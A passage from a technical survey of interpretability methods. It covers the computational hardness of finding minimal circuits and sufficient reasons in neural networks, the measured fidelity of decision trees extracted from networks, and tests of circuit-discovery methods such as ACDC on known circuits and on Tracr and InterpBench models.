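| Smallest set whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | NP-hard | Ruled out |
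| Smallest set that restores the answer when patched in | NP-complete | NP-hard | Ruled out |
| Smallest set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | Ruled out |
| Whether an answer survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Unknown |

In this table, "minimal" means subset-minimal. The row on patching shows that using activations from another input instead of zeros does not make the search easier. This form of patching is close to the corrupted-input patching of ACDC and EAP.

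"Ruled out" covers five types of approximation: finding a circuit within a constant number of neurons of the smallest, finding one within any percentage of the smallest size that the user chooses, and three types of algorithm that may occasionally be wrong or slow. For sufficient circuits, the proof about relative size does not rule out a fast algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the size of the smallest. For blocking sets, which overlap every sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out such a guarantee for every constant factor. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to put a lower limit on circuit size.

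### Hiding a clique in a network

The proof for the smallest local circuit turns any clique problem into a network. Suppose we want to know whether a graph contains a clique of k vertices. The network has four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each vertex, which is on if the input neuron is on.
3. One neuron for each edge, which is on only if the neurons for both its ends are on.
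4. One output neuron, which answers 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are on.

The question is whether a circuit with at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons gives the same answer as the full network. With k = 3, the limit is eight neurons, and the output needs three edge neurons. Together with the input and output, these use five neurons, which leaves three for vertices. Three edges among three vertices form a triangle, so a circuit within the limit exists only if the graph has a clique of size 3. Three edges in a line, for example, would touch four vertices and need nine neurons.

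A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore solve the clique problem quickly. The problem stays hard even for networks with four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. Looking only for small circuits does not help either, because the size limit depends only on k and clique is W[1]-hard. Trying every set of ten neurons in a network of 1,000 would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tests.

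For the global version, Adolfi and colleagues take a formula that joins several conditions with OR and is always true, and look for the smallest selection of those conditions that is still always true. Their network has a pair of neurons for each condition, so a smaller circuit corresponds to a smaller selection. The global problem is harder than the local one because checking a selection means confirming that no setting of the variables makes it false.

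### A quick search with a weak guarantee

For a given input, a binary search is enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is guaranteed to contain at least one essential neuron, meaning one whose removal makes the circuit fail. The algorithm lists the neurons in some order and removes them from the start of the list. The network gives the right answer with no neurons removed, but not with all of them removed. The algorithm first tests removing half the list. If the answer is still right, it tries removing more neurons, and otherwise fewer, halving the range each time until it finds a point where the answer is right but removing the next neuron makes it wrong. The neurons left at that point form the circuit, and the next neuron on the list is essential to it.

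With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests, but the resulting circuit can be far from small. Suppose the answer depends on ten particular neurons and the other 990 do nothing. If the order is random, the first essential neuron comes up around position 91 on average, so the search removes about 90 neurons and keeps 910. It shows that one of these is essential but gives no information about the other 909. If all 990 useless neurons came first, the same search would find exactly the ten-neuron circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the order, but this does not improve the guarantee.

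They argue that ACDC works as well as it does because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. But a full greedy pass usually does more than the binary search, and it reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic. This is consistent with the hardness results, since a subset-minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one.

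### Explaining one answer

Similar questions arise when an explanation consists of input features instead of neurons. A sufficient reason for an answer is a set of features whose values guarantee that answer, whatever values the other features take. For the earlier function x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the input 101 gets a 1, and its values for x1 and x3 form a sufficient reason because the answer is still 1 if x2 changes. The input 011 gets a 0, and x1 = 0 is a sufficient reason by itself.

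Barceló and colleagues compare how hard answering such questions is for different models. A perceptron here has no hidden layer, so it compares one weighted sum of the features with a threshold. "#P-complete" is the equivalent of NP-complete for counting problems.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest feature changes that alter the answer | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
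| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with some features fixed get a 1 | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees are easier than multilayer networks on every question, which gives some support for replacing a network with a tree. But finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's answer is still NP-complete. The features on a path always form a sufficient reason, but not always the smallest one. For example, the greedy tree for x1 AND (x2 OR x3) tests x1, x2 and x3 on the input 101, although x1 and x3 are enough to determine the answer.

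In a perceptron, each feature moves the sum towards or away from the threshold by a known amount, so an algorithm can rank the features by how much they support the answer, keep the top k and check whether the answer stays the same when the others take their worst-case values. This method fails in a multilayer network because the effect of one feature depends on the rest. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

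Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. They proved that finding the fewest changes to an input that alter the answer is harder for certain 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones, if a conjecture about complexity classes is true. They do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, and whether trees or perceptrons are easier to explain depends on the question being asked.

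### Averages over data and guarantees for every input

A sufficient reason is often very long because the answer must hold for every setting of the other features. In a probabilistic version, the answer must hold only with probability at least δ. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares this requirement for a single input with its average over all inputs.

In an explanation of a single input, fixing more features can make the model's output less likely to stay the same. For example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) outputs 0 on the input 100. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of a 0 is 5/8 with no features fixed, but 1/4 with x1 fixed at 1. Bassan and colleagues show that because this can happen, greedy deletion can stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid one. For neural networks, finding a valid set that contains no smaller valid one is NP-hard, even when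 the probabilities are computed from a fixed dataset.

The average over inputs is better behaved. For a set of features S, it is

v(S) = average over x of Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S]

where z is a second random input. In the example, v is 0.531 with no features fixed and 0.813 with x1 fixed. This quantity equals 1 minus the average Gini impurity after dividing the inputs by their values on S. Dividing a group further never raises its average impurity, so fixing more features never lowers v. A greedy deletion pass therefore works, and it is fast for any network if the average runs over a fixed data set. If the features are also independent, greedy addition finds a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest, though the factor depends on the network and the data.

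Bassan and colleagues thus conclude that global explanations are easier to find than local ones, while Adolfi and colleagues conclude the opposite for circuits. The two papers mean different things by "global". Bassan and colleagues use an average over a data set, which can allow a few failures and which an algorithm can compute by going through the data. Adolfi and colleagues require agreement on every possible input, so no failures are allowed and there are exponentially many cases.

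In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) measured the effect of this difference on a handwritten-digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine all the classifier's answers. Over all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks were needed. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that differed only in that block but received different answers. Many of the 4.3 billion possible images would never occur as real digits, so the 15-block figure matters mainly if the classifier could receive arbitrary inputs.

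Simas could check all the combinations because the classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so comparing pairs of leaves is enough. For a general logical circuit, deciding whether one input can be dropped without changing any answer is coNP-complete. If every combination of input values can occur, each input can at least be judged separately, and the inputs that matter form the unique smallest set that preserves every answer.

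When some combinations of feature values can't occur, different sets of features may each be enough to determine the model's output. For example, if the only possible inputs are 00 and 11 and they get different outputs, either feature is sufficient alone. Finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because an auditor has to both choose among the alternatives and check the choice. Proving that a model is more complex than it needs to be can therefore take much more computation than running it.

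### Using structure inside the network

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, avoids the hardness of finding small trees by making an assumption about the network's interior. Let φ(x) be the list of activations that a network produces for an input x. The linear representation property requires that for each feature g in some collection, a list of weights w_g exists such that

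w_g · φ(x) = g(x) for every x, with the length of w_g at most τ

In other words, a weighted sum of activations exactly equals the feature, and the weights are not too large. For trees, the collection is the set of conditions that lead to each node. In a tree for x1 AND (x2 OR x3), these include "x1 = 1" and "x1 = 1 and x2 = 0". If no such weighted sum can reproduce a condition, that condition cannot belong to the tree, so the activations greatly narrow the search.

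Boix-Adserà proves that if a network computes a tree with s leaves and has this property, an algorithm can recover an equivalent tree of size s. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in s, τ, the number of input features, the number of activations and their maximum length. For other distributions, it also depends on 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. This factor is 16 at depth 4 and about a million at depth 20. The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a network need not have the property and the trees in the vertex-cover construction can be very deep.

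Boix-Adserà extracted trees from deep networks, which shows that the property can hold in practice, but those networks had been trained to imitate a decision tree. A language model probably does not compute any small tree over its inputs, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that many networks do not.

Data is a smaller obstacle than computation. If a class of simpler models can reproduce every model in another class to any accuracy, about log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is roughly 300 samples, up to a constant factor. However, the theorem does not provide a fast way to find the simpler model, and its guarantee does not hold when no perfect match exists.

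### Short explanations that usually hold

Another approach drops the requirement that an explanation always hold. Blanc, Lange and Tan showed in 2021 how to query a network to find a small set of features that almost determines its answer to a given input. This set is an approximate certificate, which means that when its features are fixed, the answer stays the same for nearly all values of the others. The algorithm works out only the path that the input would take through a decision tree for the network, so it can explain an answer even when the full tree would be too large to build.

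The guarantees hold on average over random inputs, so they are consistent with the proof that short explanations cannot be found efficiently for some individual inputs. They also allow an explanation to fail on rare inputs. Suppose a network answers 1 unless ten particular binary features are all 0. If all inputs are equally likely, the network answers 1 on 99.9% of them, so the empty set is an approximate certificate for that answer. If those ten features were a hidden trigger, the explanation would include none of them.

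### Exact solvers

Solvers can often handle NP-complete problems of moderate size, although their running time can grow exponentially in bad cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a fast program can translate the local circuit problems into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Researchers have worked on satisfiability solvers for decades. The same translation is not available for finding the smallest global circuit, because that problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

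When faithfulness is monotonic, a hitting-set solver can find the smallest circuit from the blocking sets, and it does not need a full list of them at the start. Suppose a circuit is faithful if it contains C, or both A and B. Greedy deletion that tests C first removes it and ends with A and B. A hitting-set search could run like this:

1. Test the empty circuit. It fails, and so does the circuit with A alone, but adding B or C to A would make it faithful. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain B or C.
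2. Test B, one of the smallest sets that meets this condition. It fails, and only A or C would repair it, so every faithful circuit must also contain A or C.
3. Test C, the smallest set that meets both conditions. It is faithful, and no smaller circuit can be.

Unlike greedy deletion, the search ends with a proof that its answer is the smallest. But it may need an enormous number of rounds, and each test of a global circuit may require a verifier.

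Fixed-parameter algorithms are a more modest way to check for redundancy. If a researcher suspects that some of 15 neurons back each other up, the algorithm has to test at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of removals for a given input. This remains practical in a large network, but it cannot find backups outside the chosen 15.

### Worst cases and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm can find the smallest faithful explanation of every network, but a particular trained network could still be easy to explain. The network in the clique proof has a single input neuron and a structure copied from an arbitrary graph, and training might never produce a network like it. Trained networks could have regularities that make small circuits easy to find. Hadad and colleagues proved that greedy deletion had found the smallest circuit in some of the image networks they tested.

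Adolfi and colleagues think such helpful structure could exist, but that the evidence so far is against it because existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a method can also fail when its measurements are poor. For example, inaccurate edge scores seem to have limited the circuits Nikankin and colleagues found more than the difficulty of the search did.

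If a network has many small circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but the result could be harder to interpret because each circuit may suggest a different explanation. Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete, so there is no fast general way to find out how many alternatives a search has missed.

The circuit proofs also require an exact match, but researchers often accept a circuit that recovers 85% or 90% of a behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output to future work, so it is less clear how hard it is to find the smallest circuit that meets this looser standard. The tree results allow some error, but only up to a constant that may be much smaller than a typical surrogate's error.

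The size of a circuit found by a fast method is therefore only an upper limit on how many parts a faithful circuit needs. If the method finds a circuit with 500 edges, a smaller faithful one may exist unless a separate proof rules it out. Checking faithfulness on a given set of inputs is much easier, since it only requires running the circuit and the network on each input. But under the same standard assumptions, no fast method can decide for every circuit whether it is faithful on all possible inputs.

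## Measured fidelity of extracted trees

Most published fidelity measurements for extracted trees come from small networks and tabular data, where each input is a short list of features such as age and income. These scores usually fall between 0.8 and 1. To interpret a score, readers need to know which inputs the researchers tested and what a tree built without the network would have scored.

### Scores on small networks

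Craven and Shavlik published the first results for TREPAN in the mid-1990s. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units.

| Task | Features | Tests in the tree | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 11.8 | 0.845 | 0.818 | 0.941 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 9.2 | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.857 |
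| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 10.0 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 11.2 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.959 |

The trees are more complex than the number of tests suggests, since the ten tests for protein-coding DNA contained 36 conditions in total. The extracted trees predicted the true labels more accurately than trees that the C4.5 algorithm grew directly from the data. C4.5's accuracy for heart disease was only 0.710.

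In 2017, Bastani and colleagues compared their sampling method with CART on several small data sets. For classification they mostly report an F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive answers that the network also gives with the share of the network's positive answers that the tree finds. For neural networks, their trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin diseases, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. Their method won every comparison, but some margins are small and the prostate data cover only 97 patients. Their trees also beat the "born-again" trees of Breiman and Shang, an older method that discards unwanted samples, but that comparison used a random forest and a controller for balancing a pole, not a neural network.

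Nguyen and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 17 data sets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. They trained 100 networks per data set, each with two hidden layers of five units, and extracted trees with C5, the successor to C4.5. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model around one input at a time, and Anchor, which looks for a rule that holds near one input. Some of the average fidelities were:

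| Data set | C5 | Leaves in C5 tree | LIME | Anchor | Extended C-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 0.9995 | 3 | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.9996 |
| Skin diseases | 0.994 | 8 | 0.843 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Satellite images | 0.968 | 71 | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.989 |
| Particle collisions | 0.849 | 86 | 0.715 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Balance scale | 0.846 | 19 | 0.691 | 0.787 | 0.975 |

EC-DT converts the network exactly, so its fidelity is 1 on every task. C5 had higher average fidelity than LIME and Anchor on all 17 data sets, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. Fidelity also varied between networks trained for the same task. On a data set for recognising skin by its colour, C5 averaged 0.919 with a standard deviation of 0.112, so a high average does not guarantee high fidelity for any one network.

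### Tree size and the shape of the boundary

A larger explanation can match the network more closely, but removing the last few disagreements can make it much larger. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a small ReLU network into a list of rules that always gives the same answer as the network. For a network that predicts income from census data, the full list has 12,802 rules. The 553 rules that applied to at least one training example already had a fidelity of 0.992, so removing the remaining 0.8% disagreement took more than 12,000 extra rules.

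The number of features has a less consistent effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that fidelity tends to fall as data sets gain features and examples. But C5 did very well on the skin-disease data, which have 34 features, and badly on the balance-scale data, which have four. The balance task is to predict which way a scale tips, which depends on comparing weight times distance on each side. C5 tests one feature at a time, so its trees can only approximate the boundary between outcomes with a staircase of small steps. Extended C-Net tests weighted sums of features, which can follow a sloping boundary, and it reached a fidelity of 0.975 with about half as many leaves as C5.

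Deeper networks can have more complicated boundaries. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted ordinary trees around individual inputs and measured how well they predicted the network's outputs near those inputs. The trees' fit stopped improving or got worse once the network had more than two or three layers. The high scores above come from networks with about that many layers or fewer, so they are weak evidence about deeper ones.

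### Training the network to resemble a tree

A network's designers can also make its boundary easier for a tree to copy. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, add this penalty to the training loss:

λ₁ Σ ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖₁

The sums run over the network's layers, W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term pushes most weights to 0, so each unit depends on only a few features, as a test in a tree does. The second pushes the weight vectors of different units towards being perpendicular, so the units do not all respond to the same features.

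| Data set | Features | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | 50 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Titanic survival | 11 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 22 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A variant that measures the second term with squared entries raised the readmission score to 0.97. The penalty made little difference where fidelity was already high. Schaaf and colleagues chose penalty strengths at which the network still predicted as well as an unpenalised one, so these gains did not come from using a worse network.

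However, the penalty requires training a new network, and the tree explains that network instead of the original. Too strong a penalty can also leave little to explain. One network trained on mushroom data yielded a tree with a single test, on odour. Schaaf and colleagues consider this tree too simple to support meaningful conclusions about the network.

### A surrogate built from the wrong inputs

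If the training data are private, someone extracting a tree has to query the network with made-up inputs. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on eight data sets, mostly from banking and medicine. They fitted CART trees to a network's outputs on 10,000 random inputs, then measured fidelity on real test data. Fidelity averaged 0.60 when the inputs came from a normal distribution, and 0.73 when they came from a uniform distribution or a mixture of several types of distribution. Drawing more random inputs did not improve fidelity.

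Their credit-card example shows how such a tree can go wrong. The network predicts from 23 features whether a client will default. The tree's fidelity was 0.827 on the random inputs but only 0.253 on real data. Its first test sent every client who had paid more than 373,000 in a certain earlier month to a branch that always predicted "no default", but only six of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Another 29,928 reached a single leaf that predicted "default", although the network predicts default for only about a quarter of clients.

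The rule about large payments was therefore almost irrelevant to the network's output for real clients, even though it was at the top of the tree. Without real data, the only available score would have been 0.827, which would not have revealed the problem.

Marton and colleagues propose avoiding queries altogether. They train a second network, the I-Net, that takes a network's parameters as input and outputs a tree. Its trees averaged 0.86 fidelity over the eight data sets. For the credit network, the I-Net produced a tree with a test on late payments that reached 0.758, much higher than the tree from random queries. But the credit network predicts "no default" for about three quarters of clients, so a single leaf with that prediction would have scored only slightly lower, at roughly 0.75.

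TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues reduce this problem by modelling the training data before generating inputs, but both still need some real data.

### Fidelity on the network's mistakes

A tree can also have high fidelity because it and the network are both usually right. Lal and Mithal compared trees fitted to the true labels with trees fitted to a network's answers, using a simplified version of TREPAN that generates no new inputs. They measured fidelity separately on the test inputs that the network got wrong.

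| Task | Tree fitted to true labels | Tree fitted to the network | Tree fitted to the network, on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Contraceptive use | 0.820 | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| Nursery admission | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| Car acceptability | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.385 |

For nursery admission, a tree trained without the network's answers matched them as often as the surrogate did. The surrogate had a clear advantage only for contraceptive use, where the network was right just 65% of the time.

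The last column matters most to someone looking for faults in the network. These tasks have two possible answers, so when the network is wrong and the tree disagrees with it, the tree is right. On the car data, the tree corrected more than half of the network's mistakes, which hid them from anyone reading the tree. The number of mistakes is small, though, since the score of 0.385 fits five matches out of 13.

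For tasks with two answers, we can calculate this quantity from figures that many papers already report. Let N be the network's accuracy, T the tree's accuracy and F the tree's fidelity. The tree and network disagree on a share 1 − F of inputs, and exactly one of them is right each time. The network is right N − T more often, so the tree alone is right on half of (1 − F) − (N − T). Dividing this by the network's error rate gives the share of its mistakes that the tree corrects, and therefore

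fidelity on errors = 1 − [(1 − F) − (N − T)] / [2(1 − N)]

For the car data, with N = 0.962, T = 0.960 and F = 0.951, the formula gives 0.38, which agrees with the direct measurement. For Craven and Shavlik's results, it gives about 0.90 for heart disease but only 0.40 for DNA promoters, so the promoter tree would have missed most of the network's mistakes despite an overall fidelity of 0.857.

Pruning can have the same effect. Lal and Mithal's exact list for the nursery admission network has 280 rules. Without the 38 rules that applied to no training example, overall fidelity was still 0.985, but fidelity on the network's errors fell from 1 to 0.531. Rules that apply to no training example can still describe how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, where it is more likely to be wrong.

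### Repeated extractions

In the repeated extractions by Bastani and colleagues described earlier, many nodes differed between runs on the same model, even with large samples. That comparison covered the trees' tests, not their predictions. Two trees can use different tests and still agree on nearly every input, so this result does not imply low fidelity. But a reader may draw different conclusions from each tree, so it is risky to treat one tree's tests as the only account of how the model decides.

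Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points, extracted a tree from each and counted the test inputs on which all ten trees agreed. In one setting for the mushroom data, the trees' average fidelity to their own networks rounded to 1.00, but all ten trees agreed on only 52% of inputs. With fidelity that high, most of the disagreement must come from the networks, so a tree from one network may be a poor guide to another trained on the same data. However, a single network that gave the same answer for every mushroom could have caused this much disagreement, since about half of the mushrooms in the data are edible. Requiring all ten trees to agree is also a strict standard, and the test does not separate differences between networks from instability in the extraction.

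### How many queries guarantee a given fidelity

A measured fidelity score is only an estimate, but a large enough sample can support a guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2025) uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework from learning theory. The framework gives a number of random queries that is enough to keep a tree's disagreement with the network to at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

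Take a tree that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs. The probability that it still matches the network on all of m random queries is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the algorithm chooses from |H| possible trees, the probability that any bad one passes is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ ln(|H| / δ) / ε

For example, Ozaki and colleagues consider trees with 10 tests on 22 yes-or-no features, and put |H| at 10²², which has a natural logarithm of 50.7. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, m is (50.7 + 2.3) / 0.2, or 265. A tree of this size that matches the network on all 265 queries therefore has a fidelity of at least 0.8, with 90% confidence. Requiring a fidelity of 0.99 would raise m to about 5,300.

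The number is this high because the same queries both select the tree and test it. If the tree is finished before being tested on fresh queries, the guarantee has to cover only that tree, and 11 matches in a row are enough, since 0.8¹¹ is about 0.09.

Ozaki and colleagues assume that some tree in the class matches the network exactly. Greedy search may not find that tree, so they also give a formula for trees that get up to k queries wrong. The formula's proof omits the number of ways those errors can be distributed among the queries. For 10 tests and k = 15, they give 414 queries, but including the missing factor raises the upper bound on the probability of a bad tree from the intended 10% to about 88%.

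Even a correct bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the queries. Ozaki and colleagues tested their method on four language models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which had to choose "he" or "she" in a sentence giving a person's period of birth, location and occupation. The template produces 360 sentences, 45 of them about nurses. A tree that disagreed with the model on all the nurse sentences and no others would have an error of 12.5%, within the 20% limit, but its fidelity would be 0 on a distribution containing only those sentences.

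The extracted trees also showed the clearest bias for nurses, and the rule they contained most often was that a nurse is "she". The guarantee is mainly a demonstration here because there are only 360 sentences. Running all of them would give the exact fidelity, yet some settings required as many as 479 queries.

### Language models and optimal trees

The pronoun experiment extracted trees from small, older language models, and only for one choice in one sentence template. There appears to be no published fidelity measurement for a tree that covers a language model's general behaviour. A tree needs a fixed list of features and answers, which open-ended text does not provide.

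Recent surrogates for language models use forms other than trees, even for classification. *Learning to Explain* (2025) explains a model's classifications by comparing sentences with typical examples. *LAMP* (2025) fits linear models to small regions of a model's behaviour, using the model's stated reasons for its answers as features.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can stand in for another that outsiders cannot inspect. They compared eleven models' answers and the effect of leaving out parts of the input. Overall, the models agreed more on answers than on which parts of the input mattered. The gap narrowed when the comparison took the correct answer into account, and it reversed when both models were right. As with the nursery tree, some of the agreement on answers came from both models getting the same questions right.

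There also appears to be no published comparison of greedy and optimal surrogate trees for neural networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that solvers for optimal decision trees could build optimal surrogates if researchers replaced the true labels with the network's answers. Such a solver would find the tree with the highest fidelity on a given set of queries within a size limit. Comparing that tree with one from CART or TREPAN on the same queries would show how much fidelity is lost to greedy search and how much to keeping the tree small enough to read.

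## Tests against circuits that are already known

Measuring a tree's fidelity requires only the network's answers. Checking whether a circuit contains the right parts requires knowing which parts are right, and for most networks nobody does. Researchers therefore test recovery on networks whose circuit they already know, from one of three sources:

- People worked out the circuit by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. The network learned its behaviour from ordinary text, but the circuit may be incomplete or partly wrong.
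- A compiler translated a program into a transformer's weights. The circuit is certain, but the weights look very different from those of a trained network.
- Researchers trained a network to carry out a circuit they had chosen. The weights are more realistic and the circuit is nearly certain, but these networks are very small.

### ACDC and circuits found by hand

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found. Their best-known result is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

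ACDC included no wrong edges, but it recovered only about a quarter of the 262 edges that Conmy and colleagues count in the hand-found circuit. This was a single run at one threshold. A run on IOI had a similar result, finding nine heads that were all among the 26 in the known circuit.

Conmy and colleagues used ROC curves to compare ACDC with subnetwork probing and head-importance pruning over a range of thresholds. Head-importance pruning ranks nodes by a gradient score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. All three methods used corrupted-input patching. An ROC curve plots the share of the known circuit's edges that a method finds against the share of all other edges it wrongly includes. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

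| Task | Metric used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Python documentation | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

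ACDC did best on all three tasks with KL divergence. It also did best when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, which is a fairer comparison because the other two methods select nodes. With each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, ACDC came last on two of the three tasks. The 68-edge circuit had no wrong edges, but it came from a single threshold in a run with the task metric. Over the whole range of thresholds, ACDC did badly on Greater-Than with that metric, with an AUC of only 0.461.

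AUC can also make recovery look better than it is, because most edges lie outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the known IOI circuit. A method that found all of them and wrongly included 5% of the other edges would have an AUC of at least 0.95, even though its circuit would contain more wrong edges (about 1,550) than right ones.

### Errors in the known circuit

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits, which were found by hand, probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. They also had to fill in many edges themselves. For IOI, they linked every head in one group to every head in another wherever Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as connected.

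In the Python documentation task, a recovery score can penalise correct choices. Heimersheim and Janiak had found a circuit of eight heads by hand. ACDC left out two of those heads, which turned out not to matter for the test prompts, and included another head that Heimersheim and Janiak later added to improve their circuit. A score based on the original eight heads would count all three choices as mistakes.

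The same uncertainty affects IOI. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold far enough for ACDC to find the heads that suppress the right name, it also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. A recovery score counts these as wrong, but some could be real parts of the circuit that the hand analysis missed. A circuit can also have low recovery and still be faithful, as the OR gate shows.

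Some reference circuits also reproduce the network's behaviour poorly. On the documentation task, the network's average logit difference between right and wrong names was 0.48. The 37-edge reference circuit scored −1.6, so on average it gave a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. One 98-edge circuit found by ACDC scored 0.32. A method that recovered the reference perfectly would have produced a much less faithful circuit than this one.

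Extraction methods can also be tested without a hand-found circuit, by running them on a network that has no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues ran the three methods on a two-layer transformer that had learned induction, and on a version with scrambled weights. All three found subgraphs that matched the trained network's outputs better than the scrambled network's, so they were responding to something the network had learned. But head-importance pruning and subnetwork probing with zero patching also found subgraphs that did fairly well on the scrambled network. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist. The test can't show whether a method misses real parts of a circuit.

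### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler sets what every part does, the correct circuit is known. Conmy and colleagues used two compiled programs. The first calculates, at each position in a list, the share of items so far that are "x", so the list a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The second reverses a list. The programs' circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively.

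With corrupted-input patching, ACDC had an AUC of 0.679 on the first program and 0.200 on the second. Head-importance pruning scored 0.679 and 0.577. These figures contradict the paper's statement that ACDC did best on list reversal. With zero patching, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

Corrupted-input patching fails when a necessary part gives the same output on the original and corrupted lists. For example, some parts depend only on an item's position, so their output is the same whichever item is there. Replacing the original output with the corrupted one then changes nothing, and ACDC deletes the part. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the position information in the corrupted inputs to prevent this, but recovery was still poor, and they don't fully explain why.

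Zero patching removes a part's output even if that output never varies. It also suits compiled networks because their unused parts usually output 0 already, so patching them has no effect and ACDC can easily separate them from the necessary parts. Trained networks rarely have such a clear division. On IOI, patching with zeros instead of outputs from corrupted inputs lowered ACDC's AUC from 0.869 to 0.539.

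Perfect recovery on a compiled program is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. *Tracr* lists realism among its compiler's limitations and states that the compiler will probably never compile a full language model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are 0, and that each feature has its own direction. In trained networks, features often share directions, which makes it harder to separate what different parts contribute.

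### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to implement known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. They built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each part of a program to particular heads or MLPs and then works as follows:

1. Run the program and the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
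2. In the program's run on the base input, replace one part's value with its value from the source run.
3. Make the same replacement in the corresponding part of the network.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves closer to the program's.

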